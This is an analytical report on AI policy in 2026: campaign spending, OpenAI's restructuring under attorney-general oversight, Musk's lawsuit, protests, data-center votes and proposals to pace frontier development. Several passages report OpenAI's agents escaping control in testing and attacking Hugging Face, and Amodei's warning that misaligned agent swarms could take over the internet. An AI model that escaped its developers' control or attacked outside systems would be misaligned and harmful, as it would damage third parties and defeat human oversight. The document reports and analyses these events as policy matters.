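Democrats won large majorities in the next Congress in November, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to end debate and force a vote, but Hashim admits that Trump would still have to sign the bill. In September, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait for a new president in 2028.

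### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and their executives also tried to influence which legislators were elected. They gave to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes a count of $79 million spent by these groups on 68 congressional seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker that puts the total at $72.3 million. It attributes $44.4 million to groups that want more regulation and $27.9 million to groups that want light regulation.

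| Network | Main funders | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation under one national law | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm); Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
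| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money toxic in politics | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go towards elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million personally. The stipulation restricts less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a network's policy work, the network can spend more of other donors' money on campaigns.

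The most expensive fight was over Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that sponsoring a safety law could bring millions of dollars in attacks, but the candidate who beat Bores was not an opponent of regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

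The networks were much more cautious afterwards. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such races was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

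Public First had better results, and one of its winners was Wiener, who will take his experience with SB 1047 and SB 53 to the House. But party seems to have mattered more than money. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage makes the same point about the 11 defeated targets, most of whom were Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Legislators may still respond to the defeats, because they can't tell what caused them either.

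### What company support is worth

The election spending makes some endorsements look less credible. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and six months later a group partly funded by its president, Greg Brockman, had spent millions to keep the act's sponsor out of Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI can say that he doesn't speak for it, but legislators can't rely on a company's support for regulation when its president pays to defeat regulators.

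OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000, and Meta spent more than $24 million. Lobbying disclosures list the subjects lobbyists raised but not which side they took, so they can't show whether a company asked for a stronger bill or a weaker one. Public letters are better evidence of a company's position. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 shows that it tried to weaken a bill it later judged probably worth passing.

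Critics also say Anthropic supports rules because they burden its rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture." Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. If complying cost $5 million a year, a company just over that threshold would pay 1% of its revenue and one with $50 billion would pay 0.01%. That difference favors the larger company but is too small to protect it from competition. The highest tier of the FRONTIER Act would burden only the largest developers. The accusation is more plausible for SB 1047, because its rules on controlling a model were hardest on companies like Meta that publish their models. But Anthropic did not ask for those rules and was slow to support the bill.

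A better criticism is that large companies gain from weak rules for everyone. A modest law reassures the public and gives Congress a reason to override stricter state laws, but changes little about what the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic could both welcome the final RAISE Act because it required almost nothing new of a company that already complied with SB 53.

Defenders reply that SB 53 might not exist without Anthropic's support. Its endorsement made it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier developer could accept the law. But SB 1047 had passed both chambers despite opposition from most large companies, and failed only because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Between the two bills, Newsom received his expert report, and Wiener removed the ban on dangerous releases and the large penalties. Either change could have led Newsom to sign SB 53 even without Anthropic's endorsement, which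 came late in the process.

Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on enforcing state laws is more impressive, because Anthropic had to comply with the same laws from which OpenAI was seeking relief. But the 99–1 vote against the ban suggests that it would have failed without Anthropic's opposition. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First and the White House's hostility are real burdens, but neither has yet required the company to delay a model. Amodei has since set out principles for a federal law as part of his proposal to pace development. A bill that legally limited Anthropic's own speed would test its support for regulation much more than SB 53 did.

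## The attorneys general and OpenAI's change of corporate form

In 2024 OpenAI began trying to free its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. Because that nonprofit was a charity, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, could go to court to stop the change, which gave them more power over a frontier developer than most outsiders have had. They could rely on existing law, whereas legislators who want to restrain a frontier developer have to pass a law first.

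### What OpenAI wanted to change

Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, any profit above the cap on investors' returns would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to remove both the cap and the nonprofit's control. In return, the nonprofit would get shares and use them to fund charitable work in areas such as science and education. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise more money.

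The public purpose would have been a weak substitute for control. A public benefit corporation's directors must consider society's interests as well as shareholders', but Claims Journal (2026) points out that the directors decide how much weight to give each. They could discuss a danger at length and still release the model.

The cap mattered most if OpenAI became extremely profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors and staff could together receive at most $1 trillion. If the business paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $260 billion if it owned 26% of the shares. If the business paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion as a shareholder. It would get the same amount under either arrangement if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. Without a cap, the other shareholders would keep 74 cents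 of every dollar beyond the first trillion rather than none of it, so they would have more reason to want OpenAI to race.

### Why two state officials had a say

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so Jennings's clients were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's authority came from a California statute that makes the state's attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets in California, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

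Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan. The two attorneys general had to ask whether a charity was giving up something valuable, and on what terms; they did not have to prove that OpenAI's models were dangerous. OpenAI might have gone ahead without their consent, but investors would have been reluctant to put billions into a company whose structure two states were challenging in court.

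### The campaign and the retreat

In April 2025 a group called Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking both attorneys general to stop the conversion. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, along with legal scholars and Nobel laureates. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta a separate petition that month. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that the company's leaders had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit staff.

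Former staff knew what OpenAI had told recruits about putting the mission first, and the lawyers understood how charity law might hold the company to it. Musk was also a former insider, since he had sat on OpenAI's board.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the coalition's petition rested on "serious misconceptions", but they also promised the nonprofit control that many of the company's critics had wanted.

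The attorneys general probably had the most influence on OpenAI's retreat. The letter writers could only ask, and in March a judge had refused to block the conversion while Musk's case went ahead. But the campaigners gave the two attorneys general legal arguments and made it harder for them to approve the original plan quietly.

After the retreat, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject a later version of the deal that would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The consumer group argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

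### The terms of October 2025

Both attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the nonprofit's stake at about 26%, worth $130 billion. The table's description of the 2024 plan is based on *Not For Private Gain*, which described the proposed nonprofit as having no explicit connection to AI safety.

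| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | A separate company board | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the cap | Shares | About 26% of the shares |
| The nonprofit's role in safety | Full control, with a safety committee from 2024 | None | Its safety committee can halt a release |

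On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all the board's meetings.

The committee's authority to halt releases came from a board decision in September 2024, not from the attorneys general. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee "has and will continue to have" that authority. Bonta and Jennings kept it with the nonprofit. The California agreement can't end unless both sides consent, and OpenAI must notify Bonta before making any material change to the committee's authority.

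The deal gives the attorneys general themselves modest powers. Bonta's office can meet some of the nonprofit's directors twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. It gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California, which is enough time to prepare a lawsuit, but it has no veto. Neither attorney general gained the power to delay a model or stop a training run. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. It might therefore be able to block training, but OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this.

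Bonta also had reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The first term of the California agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the preamble praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings.

The deal probably sped up development. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, it contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Five months later it raised $122 billion. It might have raised some of that money anyway, but its leaders had argued for the new structure because it would attract investment.

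Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had tried to assert itself in 2023 and lost within days. Another attempt is less likely because nine of the nonprofit's ten directors in early September 2026 also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule a board on which they served.

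### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. These remedies could have restrained OpenAI far more than anything the attorneys general obtained. They would also have helped Musk's competing company, xAI.

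In May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding immediately. The jurors considered only whether Musk had sued in time, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

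Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult, because his deadline for suing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune (2026)). No ruling on the appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

The suit did produce sworn testimony from people who run OpenAI, and almost everything the public knows about what the safety committee has done comes from that testimony.

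### Releases and training since the deal

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of how OpenAI has kept its promises. These delays did restrain releases, and they are the best evidence that the nonprofit's control is more than a formality.

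The two delays are weaker evidence of the attorneys general's influence. The dates of the requests and the reasons for them are not public, and the committee had already held its power for more than a year when the deal was made, so both delays may have come before the deal. At most, Bonta and Jennings can claim that they preserved the nonprofit's ability to cause such delays, which it would have lost under the December 2024 plan.

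There is no public evidence that the deal changed any decision about training. OpenAI paused some training of its Astra model in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and its own finding that the model might have critical hacking abilities. But neither the attorneys general nor the committee is known to have asked for the pause. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower safety framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It left out the Preparedness Framework's requirement to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. As a result, California can probably fine OpenAI only for breaking the second framework.

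The committee had an obvious occasion to step in during the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Because this was a decision about safety, only the mission should have counted under the October terms. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit has announced no staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

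Not For Private Gain's reviewers are campaigners, and some work for a group that is suing OpenAI, but they rated 13 of 20 terms as met or presumably met. They rated three as possibly broken, including the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. They noted that OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and had not yet done so. Paul Christiano's appointment that September could meet the requirement if he has no seat on the company's board.

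### Bonta turns to general law

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by the newsletter Shopifreaks in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from the company, as the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A public interest law nonprofit separately sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

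On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by testing models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta says the company responded to the subpoena with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If so, he initially got less from OpenAI than the METR and Redwood investigators it had invited in, even though he had the power to demand records. A court can still order the company to hand over more.

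*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Neither of the reported claims depends on the 2025 agreement. A promise about what directors may consider is hard to enforce because it requires proving what they were thinking, whereas the attack on Hugging Face left a victim and records. Bonta could also bring the same kinds of claim against Google or Anthropic, while charity law gave him authority over OpenAI only because it began as a nonprofit.

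An injunction would matter more than the financial penalties, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The fines alone would not worry the company. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents counted once each would cost $200,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up money it gained unlawfully.

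OpenAI's planned stock market listing may give Bonta another chance to influence the company. A coalition including the Economic Security Project has asked him to get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing, and to check whether the nonprofit's directors are independent enough to protect those assets. As in 2025, OpenAI will want to raise money from investors without a dispute with the state over who controls the company.

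## Protests, public statements and local votes on data centers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can subpoena and sue OpenAI. Most people who want frontier development to slow down hold no such office and have no access to a company's models or records, but they can sign statements, protest and vote. Voting has come closest to limiting what the companies can train, although most of the voters seem to have been thinking about electricity bills and water.

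### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute said it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was an early signatory, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, and within six months the letter had more than 30,000 signatures.

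The letter did not lead to a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause, but its signatories could not force either to act.

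In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. The letter certainly helped, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made people curious about where the technology was heading. If the letter affected the companies, it changed only what they said. Two months after it was published, the heads of three of them signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

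Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or seriously deceive people. He compared slowing down at that point to work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Defenders of the letter had given a different reason for wanting time. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written a year after the letter by the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, described the problem as an "out-of-control and unregulated race". The letter proposed using the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and to speed up work on regulation. Both tasks could begin without a deceptive model. An earlier start would have been useful, since California's SB 53 took effect almost three years after the letter and METR's evaluators began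 working inside Anthropic only in August 2026.

Amodei is probably right about alignment research, and the letter's defenders are probably right about institutions. But six months would not have achieved much, since Governor Newsom's expert group needed more than eight months just to write its report. And if, as Amodei holds, a slowdown is worthwhile only once models are dangerous enough to study, campaigners have to ask for it when the companies have the most money to lose.

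### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported it. More than 700 people had signed at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

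The people who signed the petition to ban AI "superintelligence" had little else in common. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am also signed.

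The 2023 letter specified what a few companies should stop and for how long. The new statement set no date, gave no test for superintelligence and did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. This probably made it easier for such different people to sign, but also made the statement easier for companies to ignore, since any of them could say its next model was not superintelligent. No frontier developer is known to have changed its plans because of the statement.

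### Hunger strikes and marches

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on its managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked Demis Hassabis to promise not to release new frontier models if rival companies promised the same. Neither company immediately replied to reporters' questions about the strikes, according to Particle News.

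Trazzi's demand was much easier for a company to accept, because a conditional promise requires nothing of a company until everyone else has made it. Reichstadter was asking Anthropic to stop while its rivals raced, which is the worst outcome for a company in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, conditional promises could also help assure each company that its rivals will slow down too.

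In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the writer Robert Wright. Stop The AI Race (2026), a campaign group, pointed out that this had been the main request of the London protest. His answer is the closest thing to a concession the protesters can claim, but Hassabis added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near, so the protest may not have changed his mind.

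On March 21, 2026, Stop The AI Race supporters took the same request to other chief executives, marching to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask each to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab did the same. The group's registration page lists 189 people as having attended, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens outside Anthropic.

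Hundreds joined the next march, which went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on July 11, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*. The demand now specified that the other labs must pause "credibly". This wording so impressed the writer Robin Sloan that he joined, though he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

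The autumn protests outside company events and offices in San Francisco were very small. On September 17, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Almost nobody who had seen Coxon's posts was willing to protest nearby on a Thursday morning.

On October 20 the nonprofit Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses to call for a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United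 and the Women's March among the partners, which suggests that the cause now has allies well beyond people who worry about extinction.

No chief executive is known to have made the conditional pledge in response to a march. In September, Amodei publicly supported a slower pace, but he said the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him, and he did not cite protests as a reason.

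### Whether radicals help moderates

Reichstadter once belonged to Pause AI, the group led by Holly Elmore. Elmore told Fortune (2026) that she "kicked out" the founders of Stop AI because they wanted illegal civil disobedience, which Pause AI rejects. Both groups faced questions in April 2026 after an attack on Sam Altman. Moderate campaigners reasonably fear that the public will blame them for what radicals do.

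Research on other movements suggests that radical protest can help moderate groups. In experiments published in 2022, the sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues found that one group's radical tactics could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

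These results may not apply to violence, because blocking a road is very different from attacking a person. The effect also requires people to tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth was already famous, but few people could say how Pause AI differs from Stop AI.

### What voters decided on November 3

Local campaigns against data centers have drawn far more people than the marches. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on November 3, 2026, and sided against data centers in 40 of them. According to a breakdown by the election website Ballotpedia in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was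 Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

The measures varied a great deal in strength:

| What voters did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers outright | Alhambra, California, with about 82% in favour; Edgewater, Florida, with about 77% |
| Banned only large ones | Four Ohio communities, for data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power |
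| Paused development | Three communities in Maine, for six months |
| Required a public vote on big projects | Grove City, Ohio, for projects that cover more than 50 acres, need at least 20 megawatts or use 500,000 gallons of water a day |
| Refused to change land-use rules | Wilmington, Ohio, on four proposals to turn residential land over to industry |
| Gave advice with no legal force | Joliet, Illinois, against permitting new data centers |

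*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) states that voters in every place but Harwood had banned data centers or halted all planned ones. That overstates the result, because some of the votes were only advisory. The number of full bans is also unclear. Ballotpedia counts three in Ohio, while *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) names five towns there.

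Some of the votes threatened specific large projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents approved a ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gained a say over any development costing more than $450 million on a former factory site. The city council had been considering an $8 billion data center campus there, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

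People backed the measures mainly for local reasons. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that residents brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Others worried about water, air pollution, noise and the land that data centers cover. People also resented tax breaks. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the cost of a sales tax exemption in Texas is approaching $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso said that rural counties had noticed the state giving billions to data centers while telling the counties it had no money for schools.

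### Whether refusals slow training or move it

A limit of 25 megawatts rules out any data center useful for frontier training. Stargate Frontier, a data center under construction in Texas, is due to have 1,820 megawatts, about 73 times as much. But a town can block only projects proposed within its borders, and it often votes too late. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about 2 to 1 for strict limits on large projects. The town was already due to host a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, and the vote covered only future projects, according to *Voters Oppose Data Centers in Pioneering Referendum* (2026).

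Training is also easier to move than most other work in a data center, because no customer is waiting for an answer within seconds. If a company runs short of computing power, it can protect its training by serving fewer customers.

Local refusals have to block a large share of a developer's planned data center capacity before they slow training much. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to have 10,000 megawatts, 3,000 for training and 7,000 for customers. If towns block 2,000, it can keep all its training and still have 5,000 for customers. If they block 4,500, keeping all its training would leave only 2,500 for customers, about a third of what it planned. It would then lose much of the revenue that pays for training, so it would probably cut back on both.

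Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. That share is an upper limit on what those states might block, because a restriction may not be a full ban and companies don't build everything they plan.

Texas is the most important of these states. The sites under construction there include Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. He then lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want to pause construction.

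A pause on new permits might spare projects that already have them. No single state office in Texas decides whether a project goes ahead, and local officials may resist sweeping restrictions, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The same report found that banks are becoming choosier about which projects they finance. *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers in the state now have to seek a community's permission, which they rarely did before. Delay and expense of this kind are the most likely effects so far.

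A nationwide shortage of electricity for data centers would affect every American developer. It would work a little like a common rule, because no company would have to slow down alone. But it would be a crude rule, since it would favour companies that had already built their sites, make computing power scarcer for safety research too, and do nothing to restrain a developer that could build abroad.

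### What people support and what they put first

Polls show broad support for restraint. In an NBC exit poll reported by Stanciuc, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. According to Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. A comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a poll in which only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated AI development and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe.

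People can tell a pollster they support a slowdown without giving anything up, so these figures don't show how much they would sacrifice for one, or whether they would change their vote for it. Ruddock reports that the cost of living was the top concern for many voters in November. The NBC exit poll seems to conflict with this, since most voters called AI and data centers at least a major factor in their vote, but it asked about the two together. A voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer. The small crowds at the marches suggest that voters afraid of extinction are much rarer, or at least much less willing to protest.

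Campaigners for a slowdown could still gain from an alliance with people who object to data centers. Protesters at OpenAI's office in October carried signs about water and about the power of big technology companies. But the two groups want different things. A state could satisfy many of the objectors by making companies pay for their own power plants, recycle their water and give up their tax breaks. The companies could probably afford all of that and still train the same models.

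## The 2026 effort to pace frontier development

A town that refuses a data center limits where a company can build, but the company can still improve its models as fast as its other computing power allows. In the second half of 2026, staff and executives at the leading developers began to argue for limiting that speed directly. They called this pacing, and most of them meant slowing the advance of frontier capabilities without halting development.

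### A request for the means to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

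They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time" and lacked the tools to use it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. A company could agree with them without changing its plans, which probably helps explain why so many senior people signed.

An early copy of the list had 1,134 signatories, and the statement's website later showed 1,171. Press reports have since put the total above 1,300. Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic as a company responded in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), which noted that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed and promised to say within weeks how it would contribute.

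The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and an industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The signatories had answered the last objection in their statement, pointing out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That is a good answer for an engineer but a weaker one for the executives, who could have promised to slow down if their rivals did, or assigned their own staff to work on the tools. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

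### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay, published four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, was the first detailed plan from the head of a frontier developer. It had three steps. First, each company would host embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps depended on other companies and governments.

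The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did little damage, but Amodei saw a reason to hurry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

On November 30 he turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles:

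| Principle | What a law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model each time they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access its employees have |
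| A speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | The government limits the computing power used for AI research, or blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security |

The waiting period is meant to control recursive self-improvement. Amodei opposes letting models build their successors without human involvement or understanding, but he sees no harm in using models to filter data and speed up calculations, as AI companies have done for years. A wait would let both kinds of work continue while slowing the loop between them. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

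For the fifth principle, Amodei is open to either method but more "enthusiastic" about blocking models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He argues that blocking would give a company a reason to make its models safer, because doing so would let it go ahead. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted, if Congress gave it the power.

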